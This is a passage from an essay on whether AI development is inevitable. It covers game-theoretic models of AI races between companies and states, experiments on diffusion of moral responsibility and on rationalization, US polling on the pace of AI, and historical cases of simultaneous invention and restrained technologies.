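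Suppose two companies both put the risk at 50%, and both would rather that nobody built. One of them comes to believe there is a 25% chance that the other will build. Its expected payoff is now −2.25 if it builds and −2.5 if it holds back, so it builds. The other company anticipates this and builds too. Each now expects to lose 6 units, when it would have lost nothing if neither had built, and each can say that its fears proved right. Neither company was greedy or reasoned badly. The first company need not even have doubted that the other wanted to hold back, because suspecting that the other was suspicious would have been enough.

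"AI will be built whatever we do" implies that *q* is close to 1. With Grace's payoffs, a player who puts the risk below 45% would build anyway, and one who puts it above 90% would hold back anyway. Between those figures, believing the claim can lead a player to race instead of holding back. The people it can push into racing therefore think AI is very dangerous, and they have the most reason to be careful about repeating it.

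Lower expectations of a race have the opposite effect. If each company's estimate of the chance of a race falls from 25% to 15%, holding back becomes the best choice for both. But a company can't bring this about just by hoping, since one that holds back while its rival builds loses 10 instead of 6. Grace accepts that holding back may make no sense against an opponent you know is racing by mistake. She recommends combining restraint with communication.

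### If the risk is low

Many people put the risk well below 45%, and on Grace's payoffs they should race. Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, makes this reply in a passage quoted in the forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026). He argues that nuclear deterrence works because a country can keep its weapons and fire back, whereas a country that loses the AI race cannot retaliate. He concludes that neither side can risk stopping unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

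The post answers that the boundary depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If *W* is the value of winning and *D* the size of the loss from doom, building against a rival who holds back is worthwhile only when

*p* < *W* / (*W* + *D*)

Ash's boundary of 50% is correct if doom is as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the boundary is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the boundary is 1%. Grace's 45% comes from the same assumption, with a penalty subtracted for building, and she warned that her numbers were made up. If destruction meant a loss of 90 units in her game instead of 10, the prisoner's dilemma would end at a risk of 9%, while the upper boundary would stay at 90%. At a risk of 50%, a player would then need to be 91% sure that the rival was building before building too, instead of 20% sure.

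The formula doesn't include the harm of losing the race, because a rival who holds back can't beat you. Ash's fear of losing therefore can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear does make people more willing to race when they are unsure whether their rival will race, because a worse defeat gives them a stronger reason to guard against it.

The value of winning is as disputable as the harm of doom. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one commenter pointed out that the winner might control the resources of the reachable universe, which could outweigh the harm of doom. The commenter added that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live almost forever instead of dying of old age. Bostrom's calculation that a risk of up to 97% is tolerable relied on a similar prize.

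At a very low risk there may be no dilemma either. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −5 and doom −90. If both sides race, each has an even chance of coming first and gains on average as long as *p* is below about 2.7%. Both then prefer a race to a pause, which game theorists call deadlock. Barnett and colleagues seem to see AI this way, since they welcome automation and don't present the race as a trap. Grace's own games can't produce deadlock because building creates no new wealth in them.

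So the reply is sound for anyone whose estimates of the danger and the stakes are that favorable. But it needs evidence that AI is fairly safe, so it is no longer an argument from inevitability.

### Trading safety for speed

Developers also choose how carefully to build. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled that choice for *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

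Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, they take full precautions.

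The formulas in *Racing to the precipice* give the following risks of disaster when *μ* is 2, so that differences in ability can be up to twice as large as the advantage from dropping all precautions:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
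| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, disaster is more likely when there are more teams or more enmity between them. To the researchers' surprise, it is also more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, whereas a team without this information has no particular rival to fear.

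When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If *μ* is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. And if skill matters little and enmity is low, making every team's capability public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

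This model is relevant to a company that enters the race because its rivals are reckless. In most of these cases, a new entrant makes every team less careful, including itself. However, all the teams in the model have the same attitude to risk, so it doesn't test whether an unusually cautious entrant would help. It also doesn't provide evidence that AI is inevitable, because in the model some team always finishes and no team can stay out.

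Grace also built a richer model in which two players divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and each benefits from part of the other's safety work. One of her examples seems to clearly favor racing. Unaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't share its makers' goals, has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts no effort into safety and has a 5% chance of spoiling even a well-aligned AI, which you would never do. If you put all your effort into safety, your chance of finishing first falls from 50% to zero. Half of your safety work carries over to the rival.

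Your best choice in the model is still to put everything into safety, as rough arithmetic shows. If nobody works on safety, whoever wins faces a 14% chance of doom or lock-in. Your work brings the rival halfway to full safety, which might cut that chance to 7%, a gain of about seven percentage points. The rival will then win, with a 5% chance of spoiling the result, so you lose at most about five points.

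The margin is narrow, and it depends on the rival using your work. If only a fifth of that work carried over, you would gain less than three points and the advice could reverse. Grace claimed only that the model's answer is sensitive to many plausible numbers and that intuition is a poor guide to it. Even this modest claim undermines the usual inference that a player whose rival is racing must race too.

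### If AI is certain to arrive

Some models include the first premise of the inevitability argument as an assumption. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organization RAND, assumes that one of two countries is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. The country that develops AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If either accelerates, both lose an amount *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse or loss of control. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of developing AGI first.

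Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) at a cost of *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds the cost. If the cost is larger, it has the structure of an assurance game, though Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game. For example, if coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 16, so a cost of 10 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 20 an assurance game. In that assurance game, accelerating is best only if the chance that the rival accelerates is above 20%, so expectations can create a race here too. AGI is equally certain to arrive in both games, so its certainty doesn't determine whether a country should accelerate.

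In a second version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, which ends the game. The threat of a future race can keep both to the slower pace, but only while they expect more rounds. Cooperation is easiest when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and ordinary AI earns good returns at the slower pace. This suggests that an agreement becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer.

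Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a pause to serve a state's own interests. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers, and that pausing carries none. A state that pauses can still finish first, because pausing means delaying for safety rather than giving up. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give two thresholds. If the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race. If it is more than about 8.9 times that value, each should pause even if the other races. Between these thresholds, each state does best by matching the other's choice.

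Doubling the uncertainty lowers those thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less likely to decide who wins. Suppose instead that one state has a large lead, with an 88% chance of winning if both behave alike, and that a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader should pause, while the state behind should race to catch up. A promise from the leader doesn't help, because the state behind wants to race whether or not it trusts the leader.

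Roussel and colleagues infer from opinion polls, expert statements and government summits that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a pause more plausible. That evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show how governments weigh a catastrophe against winning the race, so it can't show that any state has crossed a threshold.

### Rivals that watch each other

Companies can change their pace as they see what their competitors do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, and its likelihood stays the same or rises as that gap widens. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability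 and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's.

The result depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarizes how dangerous a race would be. Pacing means keeping level with safety research, and the firms can't sustain it if the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Above (1 − *g*)*α*, a permanent race at full speed is not an equilibrium. Between those values, both pacing and racing are equilibria. For *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms can sustain pacing at much lower levels of danger.

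The lowest range looks like Grace's prisoner's dilemma but has a different cause. In that range, both firms would earn more if both raced than if both paced themselves, so neither feels trapped. When each firm can immediately see the other speed up, and responds by racing, a firm gains little by breaking the pace. Fudenberg and Koh prove that such firms can sustain pacing exactly when it is at least as profitable as racing for both, provided the hazard never gets too high. If these firms say "we would like to slow down but competition won't let us", they are describing a failure to coordinate, which they could correct.

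But these firms care only about profit. A disaster that killed millions would cost them no more than one that merely closed the industry, so they may race at a level of danger the public would not accept. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals see a new model only when its developer releases it, a firm can race and build a lead before they respond. In the middle range, pacing fails if this delay is long enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their unreleased systems.

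This is compatible with the finding in *Racing to the precipice* that information is dangerous. Teams in that older model make one decision and can't respond to restraint with restraint, so learning that a rival is close only makes them hurry. Firms that keep watching each other can reward restraint and punish a breach, so information about a rival's conduct can reduce the danger even if information about its ability increases it.

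The outcome of a race also depends on how much the firms trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent, that a firm learns its rival has stopped only after a delay, and that some firms are a "crazy" type that never stops. They set the danger high enough that two rational firms would both want to stop immediately. If each firm has too little confidence that the other is rational, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With moderate confidence, stopping immediately and racing forever are both possible. As confidence rises further, an endless race between rational firms becomes less likely.

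A firm can have good reason to stop even if it isn't confident that its rival is rational. With Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative values and an average delay of two units of time, their formulas put the boundaries at about a 9% and a 17% chance that the rival is rational. Those figures reflect an assumed danger much larger than the gain from continuing, so they aren't estimates for real companies. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can tempt a firm to keep going until it has seen the other stop.

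### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat the players' estimates of the danger as fixed. In practice, estimates change as researchers learn more, so waiting has a value that a model with a single choice between building and not building leaves out. Two companies that now put the risk at 50% might expect a year of research to change their estimate to either 10% or 90%. They could sensibly wait that year without intending to hold back forever.

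Adding players usually makes restraint harder. Suppose ten companies could build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one builds it is then about 40%, twice the level of suspicion that was enough to start a race in Grace's game when the risk was 50%. Restraint therefore depends heavily on how many companies can afford to build such a system.

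Mistakes about *p* can have the same effect even with two players. Suppose the true risk is 50%, and one company estimates it correctly while the other puts it at 30%. On Grace's payoffs, the optimist builds whatever the other company does, and the better-informed company should then build too. With more potential builders, it is more likely that one of them badly underestimates the danger, even if their average estimate is right. An agreement that relies on each company's own judgement would fail in that case, though one with penalties might hold.

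Players in the simplest games also can't pay or penalize each other. At a risk of 30%, building alone gains a player 3 units. If both players had to put down a deposit of 4 and forfeit it to a third party if they built, the loss would outweigh that gain, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. People who try to coordinate a slower pace aim to change payoffs in this way, and also what each side expects.

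The interests of a country or company can also differ from those of its leaders. Roussel and colleagues point out that political leaders play other games at home, such as winning the next election, which can favor short-term gains over the national interest. A chief executive might similarly prefer a race that is bad for shareholders if coming first brings personal fame.

Finally, the models assume that players respond to the size of the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. They had planned in advance to test for a difference between risk levels, but the data didn't support one. One result doesn't prove that people ignore risk. But if developers cut corners mainly because they are behind, as the title suggests, they may keep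 doing so despite better evidence of danger, even when that evidence changes which choice is best.

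## Experiments and surveys on how people respond to inevitability

The claim that something will happen anyway may change what people are willing to do and what they approve of, whether or not the claim is logically sound. Economists have tested whether people become more willing to take part in something harmful when they think others will do it regardless, and psychologists have tested whether people come to like an outcome more when it seems more likely. These experiments involved mice, charities, elections and tuition fees, not AI, so they show how the argument could affect people but not how much it has influenced AI developers.

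### Eight people and eight mice

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) asked 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, to choose between taking €10 and saving a mouse's life. Participants had watched a video of gas killing four mice, and knew that a mouse they saved would live for about two years. 124 of them decided alone, each about one mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, simultaneously and without knowing the others' choices. If even one member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died, and members who had refused it still got nothing.

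Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups, and all 16 groups lost all their mice. If deciding in a group made no difference, a gap this large between the percentages would appear by chance about 4% of the time, so this result alone is only suggestive.

Most of that total loss came from the rule that one taker was enough, rather than from weakened morals. If people in groups had behaved exactly like those who decided alone, each would have spared the mice 54% of the time, and all eight members would have done so in fewer than 1% of groups. The same rule would cause most of the harm if any one of several companies could build a dangerous AI system alone.

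To find out why people took the money more often in groups, Falk and colleagues asked each member how likely it was that all seven others would spare the mice, the only case in which the member's own choice would decide the outcome. People who thought this unlikely took the money much more often than those who thought it likely. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of being decisive gives up €10 for a one-in-ten chance of saving eight mice, which is worthwhile only if the mice's lives are worth more than €100 to them. For someone who decides alone, the threshold is €10. But 17.9% of the people who were certain that refusing would change nothing refused anyway, as Williams thought George could reasonably do.

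From these choices and beliefs, Falk and colleagues estimated that the average participant valued the eight mice at about €71, and that only 8.9% would have killed eight mice for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. At that rate, almost half the groups would have saved their mice if every member had acted as though deciding alone. But the estimate assumes that people who care more about mice don't also expect more kindness from others. If they do, part of the link between belief and choice isn't due to replaceability, and the true share is higher than 8.9%.

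### What happened when people chose again

Falk and colleagues ran a second experiment with 481 people, replacing the mice with a charity for children with cancer. People who decided alone could keep €10 or have €15 go to the charity. In groups of eight, if even one member kept the money, the group's entire €120 donation was cancelled. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those deciding simultaneously in groups. A gap this large would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time if there were no real difference. None of those groups made its donation. Participants then learned their group's result and were unexpectedly asked to choose again. The share who kept the money barely changed among people deciding alone, but rose by another 12.5 percentage points in groups.

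People in groups had greatly overestimated the chance that their own choice would matter, which was about 0.2%. So had 87 outsiders who only read the instructions, which suggests that participants weren't inventing pessimistic beliefs to excuse themselves. Participants who lowered their estimate after the first round were more likely to keep the money in the second. They were right to believe that somebody else would cancel the donation, and the more firmly they believed it, the more likely they were to keep the money. A company in Grace's game acts on the same kind of belief when it starts to build because it expects its rival to.

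The remaining 240 people, in 30 groups, took turns and could see what earlier members had done. In the first round, about a third of those who found the donation still intact kept the money. Once somebody had cancelled it, about 95% of those who followed also kept the money. Of the 17 people who went first and held back, 15 then saw a later member cancel the donation. In the second round, the share of first movers who kept the money rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. People restrained themselves more when they could see that the donation was still intact, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion that rivals find pacing easier when they can watch each other. But restraint rarely lasted through the whole group, and only two of the 30 groups made their donation in each round.

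These results show that most people judge such choices by their consequences, and that a group of people who do so can produce an outcome many of them dislike. They don't show that people were making a bad excuse, because keeping €10 after somebody else has cancelled the donation harms nobody. The participants also couldn't make an agreement or penalize anyone who broke it, whereas companies and governments can do both, at least in principle. A choice over €10 also doesn't show what an executive would do with billions of dollars at stake, since the money could make restraint harder and public attention could make it easier.

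Economists have disputed a related 2013 experiment in which Falk and Szech used the mouse choice to argue that trading in markets erodes morals. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main effect but traced it to repeated play rather than markets. That criticism doesn't apply to the group experiments, because people in both conditions made only one choice before Falk and colleagues compared them. Repetition also had almost no effect on people who decided alone about the charity.

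### When a social norm blocks the excuse

Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide heavy losses at the energy company Enron and later went to prison. Fastow said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

Bartling and Özdemir tested when people excuse a selfish act on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway. Their experiments imitated a competitive market in which someone who turns down a profitable but selfish deal may see another person take it. The working-paper version, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), reported that people didn't use this excuse when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Where no such norm existed, having a possible replacement made them more selfish.

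In the published version, *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) write more cautiously that their data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse. The mouse experiment gives another reason for caution, since most people would call it wrong to kill a healthy animal for €10, yet participants did so more often in groups. This result could still fit the theory if no firm norm applied, as 46% of people killed a mouse even when they decided alone. But if researchers can tell whether a norm was clear only by seeing whether people obeyed it, the theory predicts very little.

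If norms do limit the excuse that somebody else would have done it, its use among AI developers depends largely on whether they regard building a risky system as shameful or admirable. A chemist who makes nerve gas can't easily offer that excuse to friends. An engineer at Mechanize can offer it for automation to people who already think automation is good, but doesn't need it with them. The excuse would matter most to developers who think their work is dangerous but whose colleagues don't condemn it.

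### Coming to like what seems likely

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) proposed that people adjust their wishes to fit their expectations. They play down something they want if it seems unlikely, like the fox in Aesop's fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach must be sour. They also find good in something unwelcome if they expect it to happen, as if a lemon were sweet. The paper called this anticipatory rationalization because it happens before the event.

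In the week before the US presidential election of November 2000, researchers surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each questionnaire began with one of five forecasts attributed to experts, ranging from an eight-point win for Al Gore to an eight-point win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be for them. Republicans liked Bush less when he seemed likely to lose, and liked Gore more when he seemed likely to win. Democrats also cooled on Gore as his chances fell, but the evidence that they warmed to Bush was weak. People who supported neither party showed no such pattern.

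People who see a forecast that a candidate will win also learn that many others support him, so they may have been following the crowd. Kay and colleagues ruled this out in their other study by choosing a decision in which the public had no say. They told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. The change was either an increase or a cut, and either very large or very small. Students rated a very large increase as less bad when it seemed more likely, and a very large cut as less attractive when it seemed less likely. Likelihood made no difference to their ratings of very small changes. Kay and colleagues think earlier researchers found no effect with events such as a rise in sports ticket prices because students cared too little about them to need consoling.

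The tuition study is the cleaner of the two, but it divided 203 students among 12 versions of the questionnaire, or about 17 for each. An 80% chance is also well short of inevitable. Students preferred cuts to increases throughout. Kay and colleagues measured only opinions, and someone who finds an increase less bad may still protest against it.

Surveys had long found that people rate likely events as more desirable, but this could be because they come to approve of what they expect or because wishful thinking leads them to expect what they want. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in ordinary debate. Barnett and colleagues, for example, may have come to welcome full automation because they expected it, or to expect it because they welcomed it, or they may have reached each conclusion on its own evidence. Kay and colleagues changed only the forecast in their experiments and showed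 that expectation can influence approval. If the same is true of AI, calling it inevitable would make some worried people less hostile without giving them any reason to think it beneficial. The effect would be strongest among those with the most to gain or lose.

### When the change arrives

Kristin Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) tested whether opinions shift further when an expected change takes effect. It compared opinions in the days before and after San Francisco banned plastic water bottles, Ontario introduced a limited smoking ban and Donald Trump became president. People knew each change was coming, but they emphasized its good points more once it had begun. Laurin registered the plan for one of the three studies in advance, which prevents a researcher from choosing the analysis that gives the best result.

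Some of the samples were small. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin used a Facebook page to survey 29 San Franciscans on the day before the bottle ban and 50 in the following week. At least 21 of the later group had therefore not answered before the ban, and they may have differed from the earlier group in other ways. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the ban from that of anything else that happened at the time. The size of the effect also varies. Support for abortion rights rose in the year after the US Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade, but attitudes shifted less after the court legalized same-sex marriage, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*.

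These results suggest that a confident prediction may not be enough to win people over, because living with a change seems to affect opinion in a way that expecting it doesn't. San Franciscans knew on the day before the bottle ban that it was certain, but they still viewed it less favorably than residents did a week later.

In the United States, people have become more worried about AI as they have begun to use it, although on that reasoning they should have warmed to it. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of 1,001 registered voters surveyed in December 2025 were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier. The rise was 13 points among voters under 30, who are three times as likely as those over 64 to use AI at least monthly. Rationalization may still be reducing worry, but if so, something else is increasing it more. One possible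 reason is that AI, unlike a bottle ban, keeps changing after it arrives, so people never have a settled situation to get used to.

To test the inevitability argument directly, researchers would randomly assign some people to be told that nobody can stop AI and others that a slowdown is difficult but possible, then ask both groups how strongly they support regulation. They would also have to check that the messages had changed what people believed. Otherwise, a null result could mean either that belief in inevitability has no effect or that nobody believed the message.

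### How fast Americans want AI to develop

In repeated polls, most Americans have said the pace of AI is too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research organisation. Of those surveyed, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and most of the rest thought the pace was about right. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans.

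Other pollsters had similar results earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, 63% said too quickly, 2% said too slowly, and 16% were not sure. YouGov (2026) found 71% saying too fast in early May. In YouGov's next poll, about three weeks later, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said too fast, a smaller gap than in AP-NORC's September poll. Republicans may have changed their minds as Trump spoke out against slowing down, but the two pollsters used different samples and questions, so comparing their results can't show whether that happened.

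Many Americans also wanted to slow AI development before the public quarrel of 2026. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 72% wanted to slow it down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In a 2026 University of Pennsylvania survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*.

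Some of these polls come from organisations that advocate a position, and question wording can influence the answers. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that two-thirds of US adults thought such AI likely to cause significant harm to humanity if developed "without proper safeguards". Few people would expect good results from anything developed that way. But AP-NORC and Pew asked a simple question about pace, with answers on both sides, and still found large majorities who thought AI was moving too fast. These results are good evidence of what Americans want, but they don't show how much Americans would give up to get it.

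### Slower, but ahead of China

The most often mentioned drawback of slowing AI down is losing ground to China. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 US adults in mid-September 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Yet most also thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China.

The United States can slow down and stay ahead of China if both countries slow down, or if its lead is large enough that it can lose some of it and still be ahead. If only the United States slows and China is close behind, the two goals conflict. The answers don't show which goal people would choose in that case, or whether they see the contest as an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma.

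Fox News came closer to asking voters to choose. Eight in ten preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But a voter could choose careful development without accepting that China would win as a result. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. People rated each aim separately, so they could support both without choosing between them.

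The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes a respondent who rejected the argument from competition. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, couldn't see why China's AI development should stop Americans from responding more humanely than by saying, "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it."

There is less evidence about opinion in China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares how strongly people in seven countries agreed, on a seven-point scale, that AI requires regulation. Support was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in India and South Africa. This is weak evidence against the idea that the Chinese public opposes all restraint, because someone can want rules on privacy or fraud and also want AI to advance as fast as possible. People may also answer less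 candidly where they fear criticizing the government, and a government without competitive elections may pay less attention to their answers.

### Wanting a slowdown and believing in one

A person can think AI is moving too fast and also think that nothing can slow it. The questions about pace measure only the first opinion. Two other people in the Los Angeles Times story expected AI to advance whatever they did. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, expected AI to threaten his job and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Kelly Opp, a Republican in New Mexico, thought AI would keep progressing by itself but said the speed didn't really bother her. Neither drew the accelerationist conclusion that they should help it along.

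Theusch is probably right about one truck driver, but the 64% of adults who think AI is developing too fast could do much more if they voted on it. Pollsters studying powerlessness would therefore need to ask separately about what individuals, companies and governments could do.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to study why some people support slowing AI or banning certain advanced kinds. It examines several possible explanations, including how dangerous people think AI is and how much they trust the government and AI companies to control it. Trusting the government to control AI is similar to believing that a slowdown is possible, but someone might trust American officials at home and still doubt that they could restrain developers abroad. Because the survey measured these attitudes at the same time, a link between them couldn't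 show whether distrust makes people want a slowdown or whether people who already dislike AI come to distrust everyone in charge of it.

The polls don't show what people who run AI companies think, and their views may differ sharply from the public's. Vox reported that Jack Clark of Anthropic saw the 2023 poll as a sign of a gap between elite and popular opinion. In 2026, AI company staff signed a public statement about the pace of AI, but those who chose to sign are not a representative sample of their colleagues. An executive's claim that nobody can slow AI is also weak evidence of what the executive believes, because investors and legislators may treat the company more favorably if they accept the claim.

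## The historical record of technologies raced for, slowed or given up

People who think AI will arrive no matter what anyone chooses often appeal to history. They argue that useful inventions have appeared once the knowledge and tools to make them existed, regardless of who wanted them or tried to stop them. Their best evidence is that different people have often invented the same thing at about the same time.

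### Inventions made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions, each credited to more than one person. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both devised calculus, Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley both discovered oxygen, and three astronomers measured the distance to a star in 1838. Ogburn thought the tools and ideas available to inventors explained this better than their genius did. *Social Change*, a 1924 review of Ogburn's theory, summarizes it as the view that existing culture makes inventions possible "and in fact inevitable".

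The sociologist of science Robert Merton (1963) held that every scientific discovery is in principle a multiple one, made independently by more than one person, and that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. Scientists, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had by then been pointing out multiple discoveries for more than a century. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes one of Merton's examples, the chemist Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries that remained unknown after his death and that other people made again. Merton's hypothesis is hard to test, because when only one person is known to have made a discovery, he can say that rivals were close and gave up when they heard the news.

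Barnett and colleagues add three examples of near-simultaneous invention. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminum in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

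In The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly reasons that if inventions were inevitable, inventors would be interchangeable, and that cases of several people independently inventing the same thing show that they are. But inventors would also be interchangeable if many people were pursuing the same goal and nobody was trying to stop them. Hall and Héroult, for example, both wanted to make cheap aluminum, and if either had never worked on it, the world would still have had it at about the same time. So although simultaneous discovery is good evidence that no single inventor is needed, it is almost no evidence about what happens when a whole society, or several together, decides to reject or delay a technology.

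The 1922 list is especially weak evidence on that point because about four-fifths of its entries come from mathematics and the natural sciences, and people seldom have a reason to refuse a theorem. Only 13 are mechanical inventions such as the sewing machine and the steamboat.

The list also includes some long delays. Gregor Mendel worked out the basic laws of heredity by 1865, but hardly anyone noticed until three botanists independently reached similar results in 1900. The jet engine could also have come sooner. Whittle applied for a patent in 1930, but let it lapse in 1935 because he couldn't afford the renewal fee and the British Air Ministry wouldn't pay it.

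Grace gives penicillin as an example with more at stake. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. The case does show that an enormous benefit may not be enough to make a technology arrive promptly. But because penicillin was neglected rather than deliberately held back, it isn't evidence that people can refuse something they know they want.

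Kelly also points to steady trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he says continue despite attempts to shift them. But for many years chip companies planned their research around a shared roadmap based on that trend, so it stayed steady partly because they worked hard to keep it going.

In *Are technologies inevitable*, the economist Matt Clancy concludes that policy can probably do a lot to change the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones will tend to appear eventually in some form. This supports the modest claim that transformative AI will come one day, but is evidence against the idea that the date is fixed.

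### When competition leaves little choice

Many scholars of technology reject even the modest claim. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) reports that historians and sociologists of technology consider such ideas "laughable", because whenever they study a technology closely, they find people making choices. For example, household refrigerators run on electric motors rather than gas because electricity companies influenced consumers decades ago. But a gas refrigerator would also have kept food cold, so the example shows that people chose the motor, but not whether they could have done without refrigeration.

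In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that both sides can be right, depending on the scale they look at. Someone who studies one product over ten years sees engineers, managers and regulators shaping it, while someone who compares many societies over centuries sees them converge. Dafoe explained the convergence by a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies adopt different technologies and institutions for many reasons, but those whose choices bring wealth or military strength conquer their neighbors, outgrow them or get copied by them, and the others change or disappear. This can happen even if nobody wants the result.

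On this account, determinism is a matter of degree and should be weakest where competition is weak. Japan is an example. Guns had been central to its civil wars in the sixteenth century. After the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country in the early seventeenth century, they restricted gunmaking to a few places, and Japanese firearms changed little for more than two hundred years. Historians disagree about how deliberate this was, but a country at peace and protected by the sea could manage without better guns. When American warships arrived in 1853, that protection ended and Japan rearmed quickly.

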